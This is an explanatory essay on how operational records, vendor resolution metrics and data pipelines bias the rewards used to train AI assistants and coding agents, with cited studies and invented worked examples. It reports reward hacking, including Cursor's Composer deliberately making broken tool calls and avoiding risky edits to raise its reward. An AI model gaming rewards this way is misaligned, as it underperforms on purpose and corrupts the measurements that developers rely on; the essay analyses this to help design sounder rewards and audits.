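Hearts and return visits come from users, while an organisation's staff and software create operational records, such as ticket statuses, merge decisions and billing codes, under rules, deadlines and incentives. These records partly reflect how the organisation works, so they can change while the outcome stays the same. An assistant trained on them can learn the organisation's habits along with its good answers. Operational records often look more objective than a thumbs-up, and some are, such as whether a program passes a test.

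### Who or what creates the record

| Record | Who or what creates it | What can change it besides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket marked "solved" | A support worker, or a script after a period of silence | Targets for closing tickets, the length of the time limit |
| Handling time | A timer in the support software | How many chats the worker has open |
| Refund | A worker with limited authority | Company policy, a wish to end the chat |
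| Merged or reverted code | A maintainer or a clean-up program | Duplicates, changed plans |
| Passed tests | A test program | Which tests exist |
| Laboratory order | A clinician | Ward routine, worry about the patient |
| Billing code | A clinician or clerk | Payment rules |

*Closing stale tickets with the Tickets API*, a guide from the support software maker Zendesk, includes a sample script that marks inactive tickets "solved" and adds a comment giving inactivity as the reason. If nobody fixed the customer's problem, "solved" is a measurement error. If the script wrote "closed" instead, the record would be accurate, but a developer who used it to mean "solved" would be making a specification error. A developer who exports the status without the comment can't tell the tickets a person solved from those the script marked.

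Deadlines affect records too. GitLab's *Metrics definitions* describes first reply time as the time from a ticket's creation to the first public reply, and lists performance measurement as one use of such metrics. A worker close to a deadline can record a first reply by writing "we're looking into this". An assistant trained to favour quickly answered tickets could learn to do the same.

### When silence counts as success

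Intercom charges $0.99 for each problem that its support assistant, Fin, resolves. It counts a *confirmed* resolution when the customer writes something like "that helped". It counts an *assumed* resolution when the customer gets an answer and then leaves, or goes silent for 24 hours, without asking for more help. This includes chats that customers leave in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the chat to a person.

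Other vendors have similar rules. In Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a session can count as "Resolved implied" if it times out while the assistant isn't waiting for the user's input. Zendesk requires 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI model check that the answer was relevant. Another Zendesk scheme has a separate "Undefined" state, which often covers customers who dropped off. These documents show how vendors define a resolution, but they don't measure how many silent customers got what they needed.

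The definition can reverse a comparison between two assistants. Here are invented results for 1,000 chats with each:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolutions | 500 | 400 |
| Silent departures, problem resolved | 100 | 100 |
| Silent departures, problem unresolved | 100 | 300 |
| Customers who asked for more help | 300 | 200 |
| Success rate if silence counts | 70% | 80% |
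| True success rate | 60% | 50% |

A reward model fitted to the recorded rates scores B's answers 0.54 higher than A's. Fitted to the true rates, it would score them 0.41 lower. If the original model writes answers like A's and B's equally often and β is 1, training with the recorded rates raises the share of answers like B's to 63%, whereas training with the true rates would lower it to 40%.

At $0.99 per resolution, B also earns the vendor $99 more per 1,000 chats. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, but not if they phone or email instead. This puts A ahead only if more than half of the unresolved silent customers return to the same conversation. evidueMaker (2026) raised this gap on Intercom's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. One reply gave more importance to deflection (keeping cases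 away from staff). If that is the target quantity, B is the better assistant, because only 200 of its customers asked for more help.

Intercom and Microsoft both treat silence after a question from the assistant differently from silence after an answer. This makes sense for billing, but the resulting count of resolved conversations would make a poor reward. Suppose 40% of customers leave after the first message, whatever it contains. They all count as resolved if the assistant guesses at an answer, but none do if it asks what went wrong. Training on the count would therefore discourage clarifying questions, as training on delayed thumbs-up can.

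### Handling time, refunds and good workers

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an assistant that Alibaba had trained on service chats, order details and customer information. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave it to 2,895 randomly chosen support workers out of 5,940, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which workers could send, edit or ignore.

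Access to the assistant cut the time to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of chats by 1.1%, and raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how often customers came back about the same issue within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues suggest this was because Alibaba had not changed its rules on what workers could do for customers, so the assistant could improve the conversation without offering any new remedy. A developer who looked only at handling time or ratings would have missed the lack of a detectable effect on repeat contacts.

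Handling time is also hard to attribute to an answer. The average chat lasted 466 seconds, but the worker spent 181 of those seconds on other customers, so the same answer takes longer on a busy day. A short chat also saves little time if the customer has to return. Suppose one kind of answer takes eight minutes and 10% of customers come back, while another takes five minutes and 50% come back. If each repeat chat takes as long as the first and is as likely to lead to another, the average time per solved problem is 8/0.9 = 8.9 minutes for the first kind and 5/0.5 = 10 minutes for the second.

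A worker may issue a refund to compensate a customer for a real fault or to end an argument. An assistant rewarded for issuing refunds would give away money, but if it were penalised for them, it would learn to talk customers out of refunds they were owed. The developer needs to know whether the customer was entitled to the money and can't determine that from the payment record alone.

A developer can also label records by the performance of the worker who wrote them, so that the assistant learns from the best staff. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a GPT-based assistant for technical support. According to Ni and colleagues' summary of the paper, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour, especially for less skilled workers, while satisfaction and resolution rates changed little on average. The evidence was consistent with the assistant spreading the practices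 of more capable workers.

Whether this teaches good practice depends on how the company measures performance. Suppose one worker closes 3 tickets an hour and 40% of those customers return, while another closes 2.5 and 10% return. The first worker looks more productive by tickets closed, but permanently solves only 1.8 problems an hour, compared with 2.25 for the second.

Luck also affects such labels. In Alibaba's trial, the estimated effect of access to the assistant on ratings was +0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings and −0.28 for the fifth with the highest. Part of this difference may be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move back towards the average. Among workers in the lowest fifth who had the assistant, ratings rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect, though they would probably have risen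 somewhat without it. A "top performer" label based on one month's ratings would have the same weakness.

### Learning from closed tickets

Closed tickets also contain replies that an assistant can imitate. But staff may have based an accurate reply on records the assistant can't open, and imitating that reply teaches the assistant to state facts it can't check. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in support logs from a referral programme at T-Tech.

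A language model split 2,760 staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared them with the documents and customer data available to the assistant. It fully confirmed 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of replies had no unconfirmed claims. About half of the unconfirmed claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete, so many of them may have been true.

Stoianov and colleagues therefore rewarded the assistant for covering only the confirmed claims, and reduced the reward when its own claims lacked support in the evidence it had retrieved. When they rewarded coverage alone, an AI judge flagged 76.7% of the assistant's text answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. With the final reward, which also penalised rule-breaking and overlong output, the judge flagged 8.6%.

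In a live test with about 17,500 conversations per version, the new assistant closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Because a closed conversation doesn't always mean a solved problem, the team also checked repeat contact within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found errors in 9.3% of the new assistant's reviewed conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. The agreement between these measures makes a real improvement likely. Still, if the closure and repeat-contact rates cover the same conversations, at least 9.7% of the new assistant's conversations were closed without a human and followed by another contact within 48 hours, perhaps about something else.

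Imitating how staff write did not help. A version of the assistant trained to match templates of staff replies won 74% of untied comparisons on how well it matched them, but in an earlier live trial it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, against 84.4% for the final version.

*Before the Ticket* (2026) describes another assistant for users of a research computing centre, also trained on resolved tickets. Its instructions forbid it to claim that it has performed back-end actions. Without this rule, the assistant could copy a sentence like "I've increased your storage limit", which was true when a staff member wrote it.

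### Merged code and passed tests

A maintainer's decision to merge or reject a pull request (a proposed change to a code base) suggests whether the change was good. Cursor's measure of whether edits persist relies on a similar inference. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tested the inference about pull requests by reading 717 that AI agents had written for open-source projects.

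Only 35.7% of the rejected requests had clearly failed on technical grounds. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication, inactivity or newer work, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation. Merges are ambiguous too. In 15.4% of them, the agent had needed a reviewer's feedback or a reviewer had added code, so rewarding the agent for these merges gives it credit for someone else's corrections.

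These errors differ between agents. The table combines the rejection rates that Peralta and colleagues report for two agents with the reasons they found in their sample:

| | Devin | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rejected | 46% | 29% |
| Share of rejections with a clear technical failure | 24% | 48% |
| Requests rejected for a clear technical failure | 11% | 14% |
| The same, if all unexplained rejections were failures | 25% | 24% |

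Devin looks much worse when judged by rejections, but the two agents are too close on technical failures to rank with a sample this size. They also worked on different projects, so even the last two rows don't measure skill alone.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used similar outcomes at Meta to calibrate a language model that judges code changes, by rewriting the model's instructions rather than retraining it. Before that, a second model read each change along with its outcome and set aside cases where nothing visible explained the outcome. It set aside 60% of changes that people had abandoned after review, 32% of abandoned drafts and 5.5% of merged changes. Reviewers had given a reason in 38 of the reviewed cases it set aside, and 24 of those involved duplicates, newer work or a program that closed old changes.

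To test this filter, Shahidi and colleagues deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels in a set of 185 changes. The filter reduced the error rate from 24.9% to 20.4%, but it was better at removing false rejections than false approvals:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes labelled as abandoned | 24 | 11 |
| Abandoned changes labelled as merged | 22 | 19 |

The errors had been nearly balanced, but now leaned towards wrongly approving changes. The researchers chose this deliberately to avoid losing good changes. The filtered labels had fewer errors overall, but a developer who trained an agent on them might teach it that plausible-looking code is good enough.

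Tests can reveal faults that reviewers miss. In the same study, two teams of engineers read 25 patches that had failed tests the engineers couldn't see. One team missed 23 of the incorrect patches, and the other missed 22. But a change can pass every test and still duplicate work that a colleague finished last week.

### Costs, orders and diagnoses in medicine

Medical researchers have studied these problems for longer than AI developers have. Their best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness, and less money was spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care. Correcting the disparity would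 have raised the percentage of Black patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This was a specification error, because even perfectly accurate cost records would have produced the same result. The error was also differential, because the gap between cost and need varied with the patient's race. An assistant trained to recommend the care that similar patients received in the past could make the same error.

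An order for a laboratory test contains information about the patient, whatever the result. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 kinds of test, the presence of an order was associated with whether the patient survived for three years. In 118 of the 174 tests where the study compared the two, the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. This matters for an assistant that learns from patient records.

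A later review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, explains how this can happen. Hospitals collect routine samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, while clinicians often order tests at other hours because they are worried about a patient. Researchers once attributed a daily pattern in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of sicker patients.

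A model that predicts survival can use the timing of test orders as a sign of a clinician's worry. An assistant that orders tests can't rely on timing in the same way, because its own order at three in the morning doesn't mean a clinician has seen something alarming. The more orders the assistant places, the less their timing reveals about patients.

Training a clinical assistant only on well-filled records also over-represents sick people, who tend to have more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Compared with the healthiest group, patients in the fourth class of a standard health scale had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many with medication orders.

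### Checking records against other evidence

In a record-check study, researchers compare an entry with a source that doesn't depend on the same decision. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* compared doctors' coded diagnoses with diagnoses calculated from measurements, using at least two readings above a threshold at least 30 days apart. Doctors hadn't coded the condition for 39.8% of patients with high blood pressure, 21.6% with high blood lipids and 5.2% with diabetes. A missing code is therefore much better evidence against diabetes than against high blood pressure. But the check misses patients whom nobody measured, and a doctor may have had a good reason not to diagnose someone with two high readings.

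Sometimes the independent source already exists. *Testing bias in clinical databases* (Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues, 2010) uses blood values that a laboratory measured even though the doctor had asked only for others. Comparing requested with unrequested values helps to separate the patient's condition from the doctor's decision to test. A software company could similarly run its full set of tests on a random sample of changes, including those for which nobody requested them.

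The evidence missing from support tickets is usually the customer's view. Suppose, in the example of assistants A and B, that confirmed resolutions are reliable and that customers who asked for more help had unresolved problems. Then the only uncertain outcomes are those of customers who left silently. If the developer contacts just over 30 of these customers per assistant and they all reply, there is an 80% chance of detecting that A resolves more problems. Sampling from all chats would require about 390 customers per assistant for the same chance. The developer should still contact a few customers from the other groups, since someone who wrote "thanks, that helped" may find the next day that the problem remains.

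Auditing closed cases applies the same idea with expert reviewers in place of customers. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) used a language model to label pull requests, then had a person label a random sample of 480 without seeing the model's labels. The sample had 30 requests from each of 16 groups, some of which were defined by whether two models agreed. The researchers weighted the differences between human and model labels to correct the model's totals.

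For assistant B, the correction is simple. Silent departures make up 40% of chats, and an audit finds 75% of them unresolved, so the corrected success rate is 80% − 0.4 × 75% = 50%. Rare categories are harder to correct for. They are the main reason that, in a simulation of the pull-request audit, 95% intervals for the share of each reason for rejection contained the true share only 90% of the time.

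Developers can also compare sites or periods with different recording rules. Suppose one support centre shortens its silence limit from 72 to 24 hours and its recorded success rate rises from 70% to 78%, while a similar centre with an unchanged limit goes from 70% to 72%. If both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the new rule accounts for 6 of the 8 points. When the original timestamps are available, a developer can apply both limits to the same chats, but comparing centres is still useful if staff changed their behaviour to suit the rule. Payment rules can have such effects in medicine, and *Variation in methods, results and reporting in electronic health record-based studies*, a review of gout research, advises researchers to account for changes in those rules.

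Finally, a developer can follow cases after they close, because the timing of any repeat contact can help to identify what went wrong. Among Alibaba's highest-rated workers, use of the assistant raised repeat contact within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points but had no clear effect on later contact. These workers also spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly, so interrupted service is a more likely explanation than a remedy that failed days later.

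A customer not returning is weaker evidence, because some customers give up. A longer window also picks up returns about new problems. Code changes are similarly hard to judge, because a change from last week has had less time to fail than one from last year, and a change nobody uses may never fail visibly. A developer can compare changes at the same age, such as 90 days after merging, and count separately those that hardly anyone has run.

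## Processing: errors made in turning events into rewards

Before a kept edit or a repeat contact can train an assistant, programs must record it, filter it, match it to an answer and give it a number. The people who write these programs make choices at every step, and many of those choices work well enough for a weekly product report. Errors matter more in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever the programs mishandle.

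### Logging and filters

The first program runs on the user's device, where events can get lost. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a new screen for rating Skype calls. Ratings appeared to improve by 8%, but a bug had stopped the new version from sending poor ratings. After the team fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, the difference disappeared.

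Other losses result from deliberately sending some events before others. Skype sends its most important events first and may drop the rest, and in one experiment it lost more than 10% of video records. A chatbot app that sends reactions last could lose more of them after answers with images, because images use more of the connection. If the log records a lost heart reaction as no reaction, the reward model will underrate answers with images.

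The app's design can also change what users do. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a 22.4% drop in dismissed suggestions with no change to the model. Dismissals fell because the editor stopped repeating suggestions that a programmer had already ignored. A reward based on dismissals would have penalised the model for those repeats.

Companies then remove bot traffic. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a filter that flagged too many actions in a short time. When a test version of a website slowed down, the bots using it slowed down too and escaped the filter. With an assistant, the same rule could remove bots from the records of quick, short answers but not from those of slow, long ones. If bots received 5% of answers and always sent another message, as in the earlier example, long answers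 would seem to keep 62% of users talking and short ones 60%.

Privacy filters can remove complaints along with personal details. A filter that deletes every message containing a person's name will delete "No, Maria is my sister, not my wife" but keep "No, that's the wrong formula". The assistant then gets fewer penalties for mistakes about people than for mistakes about algebra.

### Discarded failures and Cursor's five-hour loop

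Cursor's live training shows what can happen when a team removes failed records. Jackson and colleagues first used the method on Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, and then on Composer. Software in the editor turns users' actions into signals. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from conversations with the current version, converts the signals into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no serious regression.

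The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. Jackson and colleagues explain that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch. They report these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the code | +2.28% |
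| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The first two measures resemble the signals used for training, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be. Shorter waits may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Cursor's original rule of discarding records with invalid tool calls taught Composer to make them. To see why, suppose that a successful task earns +1 and a failed one −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average. A broken call leads to a discarded record, which is worth 0. Failing on purpose is therefore the better choice, until the team counts the broken call as a failure (−1), as Cursor eventually did:

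| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |

If the original model breaks the call 1% of the time on the hardest of these tasks and β is 0.1, training with discarded records raises that share to 36%. After the repair, training lowers it almost to zero. An honest attempt now earns more reward on average than a broken call if it has any chance of success.

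The incentive can cover more tasks than the table shows. Many training methods subtract an average reward first, so that above-average results strengthen a behaviour and below-average results weaken it. A discarded record does neither, so it is equivalent to an average result. If the average reward across all tasks is +0.2, the model does better by breaking the call on every task where its chance of success is below 60%. As the model improves and the average rises, the incentive extends to easier tasks too.

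Composer exploited a similar gap by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Cursor couldn't count every question as −1, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive to ask never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they hadn't intervened. They changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but don't publish the new formula.

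One way to reverse the incentive is to credit a question with the result that follows it, minus a penalty for the interruption. If the user's answer raises the chance of success to 80%, worth +0.6, and the penalty is 0.2, asking is worth +0.4. That is better than an immediate edit with a 30% chance of success (−0.4) but worse than one with a 75% chance (+0.5).

Avoiding risky edits can also make the persistence rate look better. Suppose an agent makes 50 easy edits and 50 hard ones, and 90% of the easy edits and 30% of the hard ones persist. Its overall rate is 60%. If it asks questions on all the hard tasks instead, the rate rises to 90%, but the number of edits that persist falls from 60 to 45. A team therefore needs to track how many edits the agent makes as well as how many persist.

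Penalising every fault is also risky. GitHub's developers wrote seventeen rules for a valid edit, covering things like line numbers and duplicated code. When preparing examples for the model to imitate, they rewrote any that broke a rule instead of deleting them. In reinforcement learning, they found it important to penalise critical faults, but concluded that also penalising minor ones might be too strict and reduce quality.

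### Joining tables and crediting a turn

Reactions and answers often arrive separately, and a program has to match them. Skype matches events by call and device, so an event with a faulty identifier is lost. If a chatbot maker labels answers without a reaction as 0, an answer that a user liked becomes a negative example when the program fails to match the user's heart reaction to it.

Suppose users give hearts to 1% of short answers and 1% of long answers, but the app stores each long answer in two parts, and half of the hearts for long answers can't be matched to the answer. The recorded rate for long answers is then 0.5%, and a reward model fitted to these labels scores them 0.70 lower than short ones. With β = 1, training would cut the share of long answers from 50% to 33%, although users like both kinds equally.

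The next program assigns each event to an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, always assign feedback to the latest answer, though they acknowledge that a user may mean an earlier one. If a coding agent misreads a request in its second turn and the user notices only in the sixth, the penalty goes to the sixth answer. A model trained this way could learn to avoid whatever it was doing, such as running tests, when users discovered earlier mistakes.

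*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts neutral messages as positive if they are on a similar subject and within two turns of positive feedback. This rule increased the number of positive examples by 29%, adding about 12,310. A check of 20 cases supported the rule in 90% of them, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 68% to 99%. When the rule is wrong, it rewards a mediocre answer because the user liked a nearby one.

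### How long to wait

RLinf's code-completion plug-in counts a suggestion as accepted only if the programmer presses Tab within ten seconds. That favours suggestions people can read quickly. Suppose 40% of programmers would eventually accept a one-line suggestion and 60% a twenty-line one. Nearly everyone who accepts the short one does so within ten seconds, but only half of those who accept the long one do. Some programmers later delete what they accepted, especially the long suggestion:

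| Rule for counting an acceptance | One line | Twenty lines |
|---|---|---|
| Tab within 10 seconds | 38% | 30% |
| Tab within 30 seconds | 40% | 54% |
| Tab within 30 seconds, and the code is still there after 5 minutes | 36% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but the ranking changes twice even though the suggestions and the programmers stay the same. RLinf's experiment can't show how much the ten-second limit matters, because RLinf had too few real users and used a language model to grade the completions instead. The trained model's average grade rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which shows that the training method works with that grader but doesn't show whether Tab presses make a good reward.

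Programmers sometimes accept code before judging it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot and included a category for accepting a suggestion to check later. One reason to accept first is that accepted code is colour-highlighted, which makes it easier to read. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions but later deleted about a quarter of those, which lowered the acceptance rate to 49.1%.

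Very fast rejections are unreliable too. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats rejections within 0.3 seconds as blind dismissals, because programmers in its pilot studies hadn't considered the suggestion. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) notes that a programmer may reject a suggestion because it is poor or because they don't want one at that moment. It also cites evidence that optimising for acceptance leads to shorter, less useful suggestions, as the ten-second rule would in the example.

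There is no standard time to wait before checking whether accepted code remains. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) checked after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds because it was unclear which was best. GitHub's newer system measures accepted text that remains after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. It also separates suggestions that programmers dismissed from those they ignored, whereas RLinf's rule combines the two.

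### Labels inferred from follow-up messages

Many users never click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button but write messages like "that's not what I asked". A language model can infer from such messages whether the previous answer satisfied the user. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried this on messages from 372 developers at Google. The model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, while developers had clicked a thumbs button on 0.6%.

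The model's labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases checked: 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive. At first it often treated pasted error messages as anger, so Nam and colleagues had it extract the developer's own words and judge only those. The model labelled three-quarters of all turns neutral, so if a quarter of those labels were wrong, it missed sentiment in about 19% of turns, more than twice as many as it found.

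Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, another public dataset, after marking every piece of feedback themselves. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Human annotators agreed with one another much more than the model agreed with them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models probably find more.

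Missed complaints do the most damage when the miss rate depends on the type of answer. Suppose plain and warm answers each draw complaints from 30% of users, but people complain more politely to a warm assistant. If the model detects half of the blunt complaints and a fifth of the polite ones, the log will show complaints about 15% of plain answers and 6% of warm ones.

Reading the follow-up still seems better than guessing satisfaction from the answer alone. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared language models' scores with the ratings of 90 users who had held the conversations. Generic judges' scores correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, while a judge with information about the user's past ratings reached 0.36. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges were no better at predicting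 what users of research reports would like than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

### Whether inferred labels help training

Liu and colleagues found mixed results. They trained two small models on 20,000 conversations per setting, either by using the follow-up to label the original answer as good or bad, or by having GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to imitate. These are the results for Vicuna-7B with data from WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer ones from real users:

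| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, labelled good or bad | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that also take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best MT-Bench score but the worst WildBench score. It beat using new answers to random prompts in three of the four combinations of model and dataset on MT-Bench, and in none on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess what users left unsaid, which may hurt when a request is already complete.

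In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the evaluation is partly at fault. They planted errors, such as swapped cause and effect, in good answers and asked models to revise the answers with or without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors when the feedback explained how to fix them and 86.3% without feedback. With complaints from real conversations, the figures were 89% and 70%.

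Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the planted errors that Gemini had fixed only with feedback and asked a stronger model to choose between the revisions made with and without it. The model preferred the corrected revision 54.6% of the time. In real conversations it did so in 34% of such cases, but that figure is less certain because human and automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). GPT-4 graded Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so their results may understate the value of feedback. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revision of single answers, not training.

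WildReward gives more direct evidence that inferred labels can train a reward model. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a language model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Peng and colleagues sorted the full dataset into finer grades, dropped the remaining neutral cases and trained on about 186,000 examples. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score correct answers above stylish ones, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7%, and the best conventional model they compared scored 62.8%. On another test, RewardBench, their model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%.

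The result depended heavily on a tiny correction. Users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues had a language model find and correct 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. The table shows how often their smaller model preferred the right answer with and without this correction:

| | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, where refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
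| Harmless requests, where answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The 572 wrong labels would barely change an average error rate, but they matter because almost all of them err in the same direction on the same kind of prompt. The reverse can happen with positive feedback. Liu and colleagues found that some users in LMSYS praised a model for complying with harmful requests, to encourage it to go further.

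### Rebalancing, pairing and mixing

Raising the share of hearts in the training data, as Meta did, preserves the ranking if the hearts and the silent cases come from the same traffic. Suppose a team keeps every heart from the past year but takes silent cases only from last month. If the assistant became more concise during the year, its old wordy answers will be common among the hearts and rare among the silent cases, so the reward model will give wordy answers higher scores.

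A team that needs preference pairs might assume that the answer a user got after complaining is better than the one they complained about. Liu and colleagues scored both answers with a public reward model that was also given the complaint. The later answer scored higher 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat, so many such pairs may have their labels reversed. Apologies would also appear almost entirely in the answers labelled better, so the assistant could learn to apologise before anyone had complained.

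The last step is to scale the rewards. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose there are two answers per prompt, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. On one prompt, one answer earns only the format point and the other earns nothing, so the totals are 1 and 0. On another, one answer earns both points and the other earns nothing, so the totals are 2 and 0. After scaling, both pairs become +1 and −1, so an answer with only the right format is rewarded as much as one that is also correct.

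*SAW* (2026) describes this problem, known as reward collapse, and a remedy that scales each reward separately before adding them. In the example, the better answers would then get +1 and +2. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises several objectives so that differences in scale don't unbalance training.

But dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that answers improved when this division was left out for a noisy reward. If two answers' heart scores differ by 0.01 by chance, scaling each reward separately gives that difference as much weight as a correct answer. A team that mixes hearts with test results could avoid this by setting each reward's scale once for the whole log instead of for each prompt.

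### Auditing the pipeline

A table of discarded records, split by task difficulty, would have exposed Composer's broken calls. The team should estimate difficulty from an older version's results, so that the current model can't affect it. In this invented example, the agent receives 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard tasks each week, and its honest attempts succeed 80% and 30% of the time:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
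|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks discarded | 2% | 2% |
| Hard tasks discarded | 2% | 60% |
| Success rate in the remaining records | 55% | 66% |
| Tasks solved | 1,078 | 904 |

The success rate on the dashboard improves while the agent solves fewer tasks. The team can find out what the discarded records contain by rerunning a random sample of them or having a programmer finish the tasks. If the agent could have solved 30% of the discarded hard tasks, it was giving up on tasks it could sometimes solve.

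Lost events need a different check, because nobody can inspect them. Gupchup and colleagues number each device's events in order, so a gap in the sequence reveals a loss. In randomised experiments, analysts can also look for a sample ratio mismatch, which *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes as a significant difference between the expected and observed shares of users in each group. If an experiment splits 100,000 users evenly but the data contain 50,800 and 49,200, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million experiments. The check should cover ratings as well as users, since a user whose poor rating is lost may still appear elsewhere in the data.

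A team can also test the pipeline with synthetic events whose correct rewards it knows. For example, it might use test accounts to run 1,000 scripted conversations in which plain and warm answers contain the same mistakes and are followed by complaints of varying politeness. If 90% of complaints about plain answers become negative rewards but only 60% of those about warm answers do, the pipeline is biased towards warm answers. Saving the output of each step shows where the complaints are lost.

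The scripted mistakes need checking too. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked theirs by hand, 92% of the technical answers were clearly wrong, but only 59% of the creative ones were. The team must also keep conversations containing scripted mistakes out of training.

Scripts can't reproduce everything that real users write, so people should recode a random sample of real messages without seeing the model's labels. Two people should label each message, and the team can measure their agreement with

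κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Recoding requires a question that people can answer. Two annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) agreed only 47.4% of the time on which of two conversations would satisfy a user more. They would have agreed about 35% of the time by chance, so κ was 0.19. Nam and colleagues' raters reached 0.72 when judging the sentiment of a message. Recoding is therefore much more reliable for identifying complaints in messages than for measuring how satisfied the user was.

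The sample should include many messages the model classified as neutral, since most of the missed complaints are likely to be among them. It should also be large enough to compare error rates between styles. About 200 messages per style give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%.

Some choices, such as whether to set a time limit of ten seconds or thirty, have no correct answer to check against. The team can instead test how much these choices matter by rebuilding the rewards under each defensible combination. For example, two time limits, two treatments of ignored suggestions and two ways of scaling make eight versions. The team trains a small reward model on each version, uses all eight models to score the same answers to the same prompts, and counts how often a pair of answers changes order.

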